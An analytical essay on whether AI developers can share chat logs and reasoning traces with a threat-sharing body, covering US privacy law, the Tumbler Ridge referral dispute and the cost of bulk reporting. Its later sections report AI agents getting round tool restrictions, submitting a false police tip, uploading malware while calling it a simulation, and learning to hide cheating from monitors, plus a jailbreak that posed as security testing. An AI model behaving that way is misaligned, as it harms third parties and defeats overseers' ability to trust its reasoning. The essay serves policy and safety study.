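Technology companies usually rely on their privacy policies for consent, but lawyers often question whether that is enough (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*). The exception for protecting the provider is more dependable, but it covers the developer's property, not that of everyone a user might attack.

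Developers use the emergency exception when they call the police. It applies when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires it to disclose the information without delay. A ransomware attack that shuts down an intensive care unit would qualify, but a slow theft of research data or a new jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone would not. The exception therefore covers the most serious individual cases but very little of the routine evidence that helps analysts recognise a campaign early.

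The Act permits these disclosures but does not require them. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), no US law requires a provider to report a credible threat of violence, so each company decides for itself.

### The Fourth Amendment and *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not companies. Officials conduct a search when they invade a reasonable expectation of privacy, and they normally need a warrant based on probable cause to do so. For decades this did little to protect records held by businesses. In 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers, the Supreme Court developed the third-party doctrine, which holds that people who voluntarily give information to a company take the risk that it will pass the information to the government. On a broad reading of the doctrine, the Constitution would not require agents to get a warrant to read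 anyone's chatbot history.

The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. Police had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that he still had a legitimate expectation of privacy in those records, because they revealed so much and because people need a phone to take part in modern life. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) notes that the Court called its holding narrow and left other technologies for later cases.

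The U.S. Supreme Court further weakened the doctrine on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence" warrant that made Google search for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google eventually named three users, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that he had given up his privacy when he switched on Google's Location History service, and that obtaining a couple of hours of data was too limited to count as a search.

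The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It held that users had not "shared" their location in the ordinary sense of wanting someone else to see it, and that even a short stretch of data was protected. It compared Location History to a personal journal, and to emails and documents that people regard as their own even though a company stores them. A lower court will decide whether this warrant was valid, although two justices in the majority would have struck it down, according to NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, a guide from the defence lawyers' association that litigated the case.

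The *Chatrie* ruling should help users, because a chat log is much more like a journal than a list of map coordinates is. NACDL argues that the ruling protects AI chats against warrants that seek everyone who asked about a topic. Suarez and Mieczkowski are more cautious, because *Chatrie* concerned location. They say it must be combined with *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court ruling that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over a customer's emails.

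State courts have split on internet searches, the nearest comparison. Colorado's Supreme Court found a privacy interest in them under its state constitution in 2023. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that users generally have no such interest in unprotected Google searches, as Fallon reported for the law firm Robinson+Cole. A court that followed Pennsylvania could say that typing a prompt is as deliberate as typing a search. Similarly, De Mello Barreto thought in 2025 that the conscious nature of prompts was the weakest part of the case for protecting them. *Chatrie* has since made that objection less persuasive, because people also had to switch on Location History. But Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, warned that without legislation the ruling could become a high point for digital privacy instead of a minimum.

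### When does a company's search become the government's?

None of this stops a developer from reading its own logs and deciding to report what it finds. Courts call this a private search, and the Fourth Amendment does not cover it. The amendment does apply if the government encourages the search or takes part in it so much that the company is acting on its behalf. If that happened without a warrant, a court could exclude the evidence from a criminal trial.

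A developer that scans chats to enforce its own rules and then reports a murder plot is clearly acting as a private party, not as an agent of the government. Most courts take the same view of a developer that reports because a law requires it to pass on what it happens to find. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", since providers remained free not to search. A law that required developers to scan every conversation would be much harder to defend.

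An AI-ISAC could easily fall between those cases. Its analysts might notice that a criminal group often starts its prompts with the same odd sentence, and send that sentence to every developer. Developers asked only to block it would be protecting their own services, but if the centre asked for the name of every user who had typed it, the centre would be directing a search. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has already told developers that it will not tolerate late notification, and a defence lawyer could cite that as evidence that a later report was not really voluntary.

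Automated reporting adds a legal complication. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Wilson* that police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known child abuse material but that no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have been more lenient. A developer whose filter sent flagged chats straight to a government portal would face the same problem. Software is also much less reliable at identifying dangerous prose than at matching copies of a known image. Having an employee read each chat first would reduce the legal risk, but it would take time and expose the user's chat to another reader.

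### What developers promise their users

OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving US authorities the contents of chats, except in emergencies, and normally tells the user before disclosing anything. Anthropic notifies users unless the law forbids it or there is an imminent risk of serious harm. Pfefferkorn found xAI's policy more ambiguous because the company asks for "appropriate legal process" and lists as one example a subpoena, which does not usually require a judge to find probable cause.

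Government demands for chats are still rare but are growing quickly. OpenAI received 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025 and 146 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. It disclosed data in 62 of the 75 cases. Emergency requests rose from 10 to 28 over the same period, and OpenAI granted one of the first 10. Anthropic reported two content requests and no emergency requests for the second half of 2025. These figures exclude the reports that companies make on their own initiative, which are closer to what a threat-sharing body would want.

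Such promises make it awkward for a company to join a sharing scheme. A company that tells users its policy is "get a warrant" cannot start sending their conversations to a federal centre without changing that policy, and customers would notice. Pfefferkorn points out that downloads of Anthropic's Claude surged after the company stood up to the Defense Department over issues that included mass surveillance of Americans. Privacy can win customers, so a developer may gain by sharing less than its competitors.

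### The dispute over Tumbler Ridge

In 2026, AI companies also came under pressure to share users' chats. On February 10, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reported from court documents that OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning" eight months before the attack. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to Van Dort. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police.

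Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision not to refer the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack. She wrote that, from what reviewers could see in June 2025, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a method and a time, and it would have referred the account under the new criteria. The company discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public.

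Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canadians expected companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way". Solomon later said OpenAI would apply its new standards retroactively, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Reviewing old cases would also reduce users' privacy, since a company can only reread chats it has kept. In April, chief executive Sam Altman apologised to the town.

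The lawsuits go further than the apology, alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. The company denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia sued in California in September (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). By December, people present at the shooting had filed more than thirty complaints, and OpenAI had asked a federal judge to dismiss the consolidated case, citing users' First Amendment right to receive information. No court has yet ruled on whether the company is liable.

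It's unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police already knew the shooter, had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms from it. The plaintiffs argue that a report from OpenAI would have shown officers that they needed to intervene. This is plausible, because OpenAI and the police each held information the other lacked. Supporters of threat sharing want an organisation that combines such information.

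But OpenAI's own threshold for disclosure, rather than privacy law, was probably what stopped it. US law would have let its managers disclose the chats if they had believed in good faith that someone was in danger of death and that they had to act without delay. Van Dort notes that Canadian law has a similar exception. Threat-sharing proposals that concentrate on legal immunity would have made little difference here, but clearer criteria and a trusted person to call might have helped. OpenAI has since promised Canada both.

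OpenAI currently refers a case to law enforcement when a chat indicates an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context and a smaller group investigates the most serious cases, with help from mental health experts. The company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it gave no baseline. Without earlier figures, or a count of how many referrals turned out to be justified, outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria are catching more dangerous people or only leading to more police visits. The Community Safety Report that OpenAI plans to publish in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*) could supply some of the missing numbers.

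OpenAI itself has warned about police arriving at people's homes. The resident may have broken no law, and Van Dort acknowledges that a mistaken report can lead to serious injury when the resident is startled and the officer is nervous.

### What bulk reporting would cost

Sending every flagged chat to a government centre for expert review might prevent another missed warning, but it would also hand over many harmless chats. Suppose a developer scans 10 million chats, of which 100 contain a real threat. If its filter catches 90 percent of the real threats and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless chats, the centre would receive 90 chats containing real threats and about 10,000 harmless ones.

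| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real threats | 90 | 10 |
| 9,999,900 harmless chats | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 |

The centre would receive about 10,090 chats, and only 90, or 0.9 percent, would contain a real threat. Harmless chats are so much more common than threats that even the filter's low error rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones. Catching all 100 threats would barely change the proportion. For half of the flagged chats to be real threats, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless chat in 111,000, instead of one in 1,000.

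A team able to close 100 reports a day would need more than three months to read them all, and by then the urgent ones would be useless. The centre would also hold the private conversations of about 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong. If no exception covered those disclosures, the Stored Communications Act would let each person sue the developer for at least $1,000 in damages, so the total could reach $10 million. However, the developer could raise a good-faith defence, and courts disagree about whether a user must first prove actual loss.

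Far fewer false alarms reach the centre if the developer's own staff read the chats first. If reviewers dismiss 99 percent of the false alarms and pass on 90 percent of the real threats, the centre receives about 181 chats, of which 81, or 45 percent, are real threats. At ten minutes a chat, the review takes one person about 42 working weeks, which a large developer can afford. But the reviewers also discard nine real threats, in addition to the ten the filter missed. This kind of error happened with the Tumbler Ridge account, which the filter flagged but the people who read it decided not to refer. Lowering the threshold would catch some of those cases but produce more false reports, and no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

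The numbers are assumptions, and the real rates are not public. A filter aimed at accounts already linked to an attack would do much better, because real threats would be more common among the chats it scanned. The calculation is a stronger argument against scanning everyone's conversations for the government than against sharing a few well-investigated cases.

### Where the logs might go next

Users and companies also worry about secondary use, in which an agency receives data for one purpose and uses it for another. The nurse's chat might reach a federal centre because of the insulin question. Analysts might conclude she is a novelist and close the case, but the file would still contain her husband's visa problem, and the centre belongs to the department that enforces immigration law.

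Investigators have sought or used chatbot histories in cases of arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud, who had argued that they would reveal his defence strategy. In a separate case, a judge held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude. The law firm Sher Tremonte then added a warning to its contracts that sharing privileged material with an AI platform may waive the privilege, as Futurism's *Mum's The Word* reported.

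Investigators can also work backwards from a chat to an unknown person. The 2025 warrant to OpenAI came from a child exploitation case in which agents knew a suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, so agents used the warrant to ask OpenAI who had typed that prompt. Stanford CIS (2025) considered the warrant properly limited, because so few people could have asked that question, but called it "a harbinger of more to come". Geofence warrants, which work backwards from a location, grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received, and Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with them.

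Investigators normally have to go to a judge to get the text of a chat from the AI's developer. Once a company had given a log to a government-run threat-sharing body, another agency might need only an internal request to see it. The Stored Communications Act mainly restricts the provider and places few limits on what an agency does with a log it has lawfully received. The 2015 sharing law limits later use, but only for indicators. Officials could promise to keep the files separate and later change the rule, and a user would have no obvious way to find out.

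Evidence on how users would react is indirect. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, although reading them was legal. People reveal much more to a chatbot than they do by opening an encyclopedia page, so the effect could well be larger. Someone with violent thoughts might stop discussing them with a system that tries to calm the user and suggests a helpline. Users with something to hide could move to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no developer can see their chats.

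De Mello Barreto warns that a duty to report only what a company discovers may encourage it not to search. He also notes that some developers are working on ways to run a model on encrypted text that the provider could not read. A badly designed sharing scheme could therefore leave the government with less information than it has now.

### Do child-safety and bank reports show that it can work?

Supporters of mandatory reporting can point out that US companies already report their customers' suspected crimes on an enormous scale, and that courts have allowed it. The two main examples are reports of child abuse material and suspicious bank transactions.

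A provider that learns of child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards reports to the police, but the provider has no duty to search for such material. The largest companies can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure to report. AI developers already file these reports, and OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026. OpenAI says the reports may include information about the user as well as the illegal content. Van Dort would extend the model to credible threats of serious violence. Companies would report threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide which cases to send to the police. She adds that EU law already requires large platforms to report suspected threats to life.

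The proposal would take a hard decision away from companies with a financial interest in the outcome, and the courts' reasoning in *Rosenow* suggests that it could be lawful. But abuse images are unusually suitable for mandatory reporting, because possessing one is a crime whatever the owner intended, and software can recognise copies of known images by comparing digital fingerprints. By contrast, asking a chatbot about insulin is legal, and there is no database of known murder plots to check chats against. Even with abuse images, companies make painful mistakes. In 2021 Google reported a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

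Banks have a duty similar to the one AI developers might face, because they must judge whether behaviour looks suspicious. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later amendments, they keep records of customers' transactions, report large cash payments and file reports on activity that may involve crime. The Supreme Court upheld the original recordkeeping rules in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* in 1974. De Mello Barreto attributes the ruling to three features: officials needed legal process to get the records, the rules covered specific categories of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. He suggests that an AI law could copy these features by defining a few catastrophic risks and forbidding the use of flagged data for anything else.

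The comparison with banks is weaker now than when he wrote. The Supreme Court has long held that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank records, while *Chatrie* suggests that users probably do have one in their chatbot logs. A payment record contains names, dates and amounts, while a chatbot log can include a user's private feelings about their marriage. The bank system also illustrates the false-alarm problem. Regulators punish banks for missing a suspicious transaction but seldom for reporting a harmless one, so banks file millions of reports a year, many of them to protect themselves. Banks are also forbidden to tell customers that they have filed a report, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic promise to notify users in most cases when a government demands their data.

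Both systems show that Congress can lawfully require companies to report a defined kind of evidence that they come across, but neither justifies reporting conversations just because they sound alarming. The child-safety model would fit best where a log records an act instead of a person's thoughts. If a user has an AI agent break into a hospital's network, the log contains the commands that did it, so a reader does not have to guess what the user meant. Congress gave child abuse reports their own exception in the Stored Communications Act, and it could write a similar one for logs of actual or attempted break-ins, with a ban on using them for unrelated investigations. The new exception would not cover someone like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose chats contained only talk. Such cases would still depend on the emergency exception and the judgement of the people who read the chat.

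## Why are reasoning traces especially hard to share?

The commands an AI agent ran during a break-in often do not show whether it broke a rule by mistake or in pursuit of a goal. Its reasoning trace, the text it wrote between commands, may make this clear. But developers guard traces even more closely than chat logs, and experiments have found that a trace can be badly misleading about why a model acted.

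Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described four kinds of unwanted action by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their web-fetching tool.

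An analyst at a threat-sharing body might see only that an agent requested a page, got an error and then requested a shortened link to the same page. The agent may have thought the address was too long, or it may have worked out that the tool was blocking the site and disguised the request. A misunderstanding calls for a clearer error message, while every developer should test for deliberate disguise. The reasoning trace can help the analyst tell which happened, and it may also show when the agent noticed the filter and whether it considered stopping.

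### The false tip in Philadelphia

In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed that week, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip, and Fortune's account doesn't say when Anthropic noticed it.

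An outsider can conclude from the form and the task description that the tip was false and that the exercise gave the model an opening to send forms to strangers. The outsider can't tell whether the model recognised a police site, expected anyone to read the tip, or considered stopping before it submitted it. Anthropic attributed most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That explanation doesn't obviously fit the tip, because in Fortune's account the model met no restriction. The model may have just followed a careless instruction, in which case Anthropic should run such exercises on copies of websites. If instead it understood that it was interfering in a murder inquiry and went ahead, it would need retraining.

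The model's reasoning might show which it was, but Fortune quotes none of it. Anthropic said it was giving less detail about each case than it otherwise would, to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected organisations' systems and because those organisations had asked not to be named. A trace can therefore be sensitive for the victim as well as for the developer and the user. Anthropic did brief the White House and notify each government agency involved.

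### What traces revealed about three break-ins

Anthropic had published much more reasoning a month earlier, in a September 9 assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a secret piece of text on a simulated network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The company studied three of the incidents in depth. From the commands alone, the three attacks would look rather similar, but the reasoning behind them differed a good deal.

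Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, because the company's systems were reachable and the exercise's fictional target had the same name. The model therefore misjudged whether it had permission to attack. When researchers reran parts of the attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often.

An unreleased research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) testing whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then broke into neighbouring systems, which it took for other competitors' targets. At its 1,238th action it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. An analyst without the trace might have thought the company's defences had stopped it. Even an analyst with the trace could easily give the model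 too much credit, because when researchers reran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

The most worrying incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this description and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misconduct by its models. By September it had changed its mind and conceded that it had been too quick to treat the model's account as proof of what the model believed.

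### How far can anyone trust a trace?

Anthropic changed its mind because of experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers took each piece of evidence from the incident, showed it on its own to separate copies of the model, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be real. During the incident, only about 1 percent of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly treated new evidence as real.

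The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it took actions outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time with or without these signs. Telling the model bluntly that the server was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, though in 22 percent of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

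The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains its behaviour poorly. Anthropic did not find that the model was knowingly dishonest, and tools that read its internal activity gave only weak hints of unspoken doubts. But the model's reasoning still misled new software that Anthropic tested for detecting sabotage and extreme recklessness in traces. The software accepted that nothing real was at stake, and so would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Analysts at a threat-sharing body could make the same mistake, as Anthropic's staff did in July.

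In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' reasoning traces leave out what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so an accurate trace should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. Both models are old, and a quiz is very different from a 30-hour hacking session, but the results suggest that leaving something out of a trace is weak evidence that it didn't happen. If an analyst thinks there is an even chance that an agent used a stolen password, and agents that do so mention it a quarter of the time, a trace that doesn't mention it lowers the probability only from 50 to 43 percent.

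Reasoning traces can still make cheating much easier to detect. Also in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 60 percent of the cheating when it saw only actions, and 95 percent when it could also read the reasoning. But when the researchers trained a model hard against writing about its cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

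A company that doesn't want to release a full trace might offer a summary instead, which is what many customers already get. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from several companies' models and found that a considerable number of summaries misrepresented it, although they gave no rate. For one competition maths problem, the summary described Claude Opus 4.8 working methodically towards a solution, but in the recovered text the model began by recognising the problem and stating the answer before trying to solve it. The researchers had no original to check the recovered text against, though its length closely matched the companies' own counts. Some of GPT-5's reasoning was in a shorthand that an outsider would struggle to read.

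A damaging line in a trace is therefore better evidence than a reassuring one. If an agent writes that it will disguise a request and then does so, the words and the action support each other. If it writes that everything is a simulation, someone has to test that claim by rerunning the model and changing the evidence it sees. A threat-sharing body that received only the trace couldn't run this test, because it would need the same version of the model and probably the developer's help.

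Such tests also take time. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out 80 days later. A warning about a live attack can't wait that long, so it would have to describe the actions and leave the motive open.

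### Why developers hold traces back

The main commercial reason is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A student model trained only on questions and final answers has to learn how to get from one to the other without examples. A reasoning trace contains the intermediate steps, including how the teacher model divided up the problem, so the student can imitate those too. A rival could save much of the cost of developing the method.

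Hiding traces gives only partial protection. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes models that reconstruct plausible traces from questions, answers and, where available, summaries. Student models trained on these reconstructions did better than those trained on the answers and summaries alone. In one test cited by Panfilov and colleagues, researchers used this technique to train a small open model after sending 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini. The small model scored 76.0 percent on a set of maths problems, compared with 68.4 percent when trained on answers alone. Genuine traces would presumably help a student model more.

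The 10,000 questions also suggest how much material a copier wants. A report on one incident contains reasoning about one task, which would teach a rival very little. Anthropic published the whole Mythos 5 transcript, including the reasoning, so that others could build on its analysis, and evidently judged the commercial risk acceptable. Distillation is a weak reason for refusing to show a few traces to a confidential body, though it is a good reason not to release millions of them. The case for refusing would be stronger if the body kept every trace it received from every developer, because a thief could then take them all at once.

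Private data is a more serious problem, because a trace can repeat details that appear nowhere else in the visible conversation. For an August 2026 study, Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 publicly posted agent sessions that still contained the reasoning in encrypted form. A flaw that the companies have since fixed let the researchers read 315,320 blocks of it. They recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Those totals include test sessions that used invented people. The data from genuine users included 62 keys to online services, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private encryption keys, 30 personal email addresses, 130 names and 36 postal addresses.

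Only 0.3 percent of the blocks contained a leak, but a session has many blocks, and 4.9 percent of the sessions contained at least one. If the sessions sent to a threat-sharing body contained leaks at the same rate and independently, a batch of 50 would have a 92 percent chance of containing private data. The true rate could be higher, since people are probably more careful about what they post in public than about what they keep. It could be lower, because the researchers relied on an AI model to label the leaks.

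Removing private details from the visible conversation can still leave some in the reasoning trace. Of 704 private items recovered from the reasoning traces of real users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible chat. Some may have come from the model's stored memory of the user, and others may have remained in the trace after the user deleted them from the text. Users often triggered the leak by asking an agent to remove private details, because the agent then listed in its reasoning the passwords it had to remove. A developer can read and redact its own models' traces, which these users could not do. But it would have to search the reasoning separately, and privacy laws that restrict sharing chats would probably also apply to personal details in a trace.

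Traces may also reveal safeguards, or the dangerous material the safeguards are meant to contain. Before refusing a request, a model may write out why the request looks suspicious, which shows an attacker what to change next time. In another experiment from the August study, researchers got Opus 4.8 to think about how thieves steal certain cars but to answer only with advice for manufacturers. The answer was harmless, but the hidden reasoning described the thieves' methods.

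Developers could train models to keep dangerous information out of their reasoning traces, but they have been reluctant to, because a model trained this way may learn to hide its reasoning from them. So when a model refuses a question about a pathogen, its trace could be more dangerous than the chat log, which contains only the question and the refusal.

A trace can also look terrible in court. While Mythos 5 was trying to register on PyPI, it noted that the site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". It next wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real users, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. If the security company whose database the model entered sued Anthropic, the company's lawyers would quote the first part of that reasoning to the jury. Anthropic's lawyers could reply that a model's text isn't the knowledge of anyone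 at Anthropic, and could cite the experiments on how unreliable traces are. A judge would still have to decide what the text proves, and many executives would prefer to avoid that risk.

Anthropic published the transcript anyway, so embarrassment doesn't always stop a developer from sharing. But Anthropic chose when to publish and included its own analysis. A developer that had to hand over every awkward trace within days could do neither. It might also be tempted to train its models to write reasoning that looks better to outsiders, and Baker's experiment suggests that this could destroy the evidence a sharing body most wants. Any rule that requires developers to share traces should forbid that kind of training.

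### Does unclear law lead companies to record less?

Companies can't share traces they haven't kept, and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, argued in comments to NIST on AI agent security that unclear law leads them to record too little. For example, a hospital that uses an agent to process insurance claims needs its traces to find out whether someone has given the agent malicious instructions. But those traces may contain patients' medical details, and the hospital can't be sure how several privacy laws would apply to the recordings.

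ICLE argues that the hospital faces unequal risks. Recording too little may lead to a break-in that nobody can trace to the missing records, while recording too much may bring a specific lawsuit or fine. The Federal Trade Commission has penalised companies both for weak safeguards and for keeping too much data. It acted against Rite Aid for using surveillance technology without reasonable safeguards, and it ordered the alcohol delivery company Drizly to delete data it no longer needed. ICLE expects companies to keep the records that a law explicitly requires and leave out more useful ones, such as reasoning traces.

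Legal risk could stop a hospital from keeping reasoning traces that would otherwise be worth keeping. Suppose the traces would save it $100,000 a year in losses from attacks and cost $60,000 in storage and security. A 10 percent chance of a $500,000 legal claim adds an expected $50,000, so the hospital decides against keeping them. If a regulator published rules that reduced the chance to 2 percent, the expected legal cost would fall to $10,000 and the traces would be worth keeping again. Small organisations would be affected most, because a large developer can spread the legal work over many more customers.

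The logic is sound, but ICLE offers no data on what AI companies record. It relies on economic models, individual cases and research on European privacy law, such as a finding that the law drove about a third of apps from Google's store. Other sources on the largest developers point the other way. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins, it had roughly 481 million transcripts to scan. These came mainly from its own tests and training, so they are weak evidence about customers' data or hospitals, but they suggest that a big developer's trouble may be finding the right record. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant files.

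Clearer law also wouldn't help the many deployers that have no usable trace to share. When a hospital rents a model from a leading company, it usually gets a summary of the reasoning or an encrypted block that it can't read, so keeping every file it receives wouldn't give it a usable trace. Panfilov and colleagues think the companies send the block to customers partly to avoid the cost of storing it themselves.

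Clear rules could even reduce recording in some cases, because a company that knows exactly when a court can demand its traces may delete them as soon as the law allows. Another reason for doubt is ICLE's own comparison of countries, which found that gaps in monitoring can persist in Singapore even among organisations that have formally adopted security standards.

A better test would follow organisations that run open-weight models on their own computers, because they can read and keep the full reasoning. If a regulator told them clearly which traces they may store and for how long, and they then kept more, that would be good evidence for ICLE's explanation. If they kept no more than before, the cause would more likely be cost or fear of lawsuits, and a threat-sharing body would have to pay for storage or require members to keep traces for a set period.

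## Can useful evidence be shared without exposing users?

A company with good records of an attack could share counts and trends, threat indicators, a written description of the method, redacted excerpts, full chat logs, or full logs with reasoning traces. Each form reveals more than the one before, but it isn't always more useful.

An espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 is a good test case. Hackers were using Claude to break into other organisations' networks, and Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers told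 Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned the accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities.

### Six forms of evidence from one attack

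| Form of evidence | Most useful to | Whom it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and trends | Officials who set budgets and priorities | Almost nobody |
| Threat indicators | Network defenders | Owners of hijacked servers or stolen accounts |
| Written description | Other AI developers | Victims and suspects, if it is specific |
| Redacted excerpts | Developers testing their safeguards | Anyone the context identifies |
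| Full chat logs | Victims and investigators | Users, victims and people named in stolen files |
| Full logs with reasoning traces | Specialists studying the model | The same people, sometimes in more detail |

An agency that received only counts of the techniques attackers used would learn nothing about any individual, but it could overlook the most dangerous groups. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026, and matched what each account did to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The share of accounts that posed at least a medium risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. An agency could use that trend to plan its hiring, though better detection may explain part of the rise. But technique counts would have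 made GTG-1002, the most dangerous group in the data, look fairly ordinary. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. It received the maximum risk score of 100 largely because it had Claude chain the techniques together with little human help, and the catalogue has no entry for that.

Indicators could have helped other companies search for the same hackers. Companies already exchange them in bulk. The security company Trinity Cyber gives the Cyber Threat Alliance several thousand a week, according to *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026). Anthropic's public report on GTG-1002 contains no internet addresses, domain names or file fingerprints, although Anthropic may have given some to the authorities and its partners. If OpenAI had received the address of a server the group used, it could have checked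 its own records within minutes. File fingerprints would have helped less, because the group relied mostly on open-source tools that legitimate testers also use.

Indicators can also go out of date quickly or point to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents rebuilt the malware until it evaded detection. Other attackers in the same report used AI access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the account on record belonged to a victim.

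A written description of an attacker's method stays useful longer than an address, because methods are harder to change. Another developer could learn from the November 2025 report to look for customers who say they are security testers, send several requests a second and have many AI agents working on the same network. The developer would have to set its own thresholds, and it would flag some real testers by mistake. The report reveals little about individuals, since it identifies the victims only by type of organisation. But a description can identify people without naming them. The September 2026 report describes two suspected members of a Chinese group by province and university department, and it mentions one student's past internship and current job search. A classmate could probably identify that student. Suspected hackers have a weaker claim to privacy than ordinary users, but the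 company could have the wrong person.

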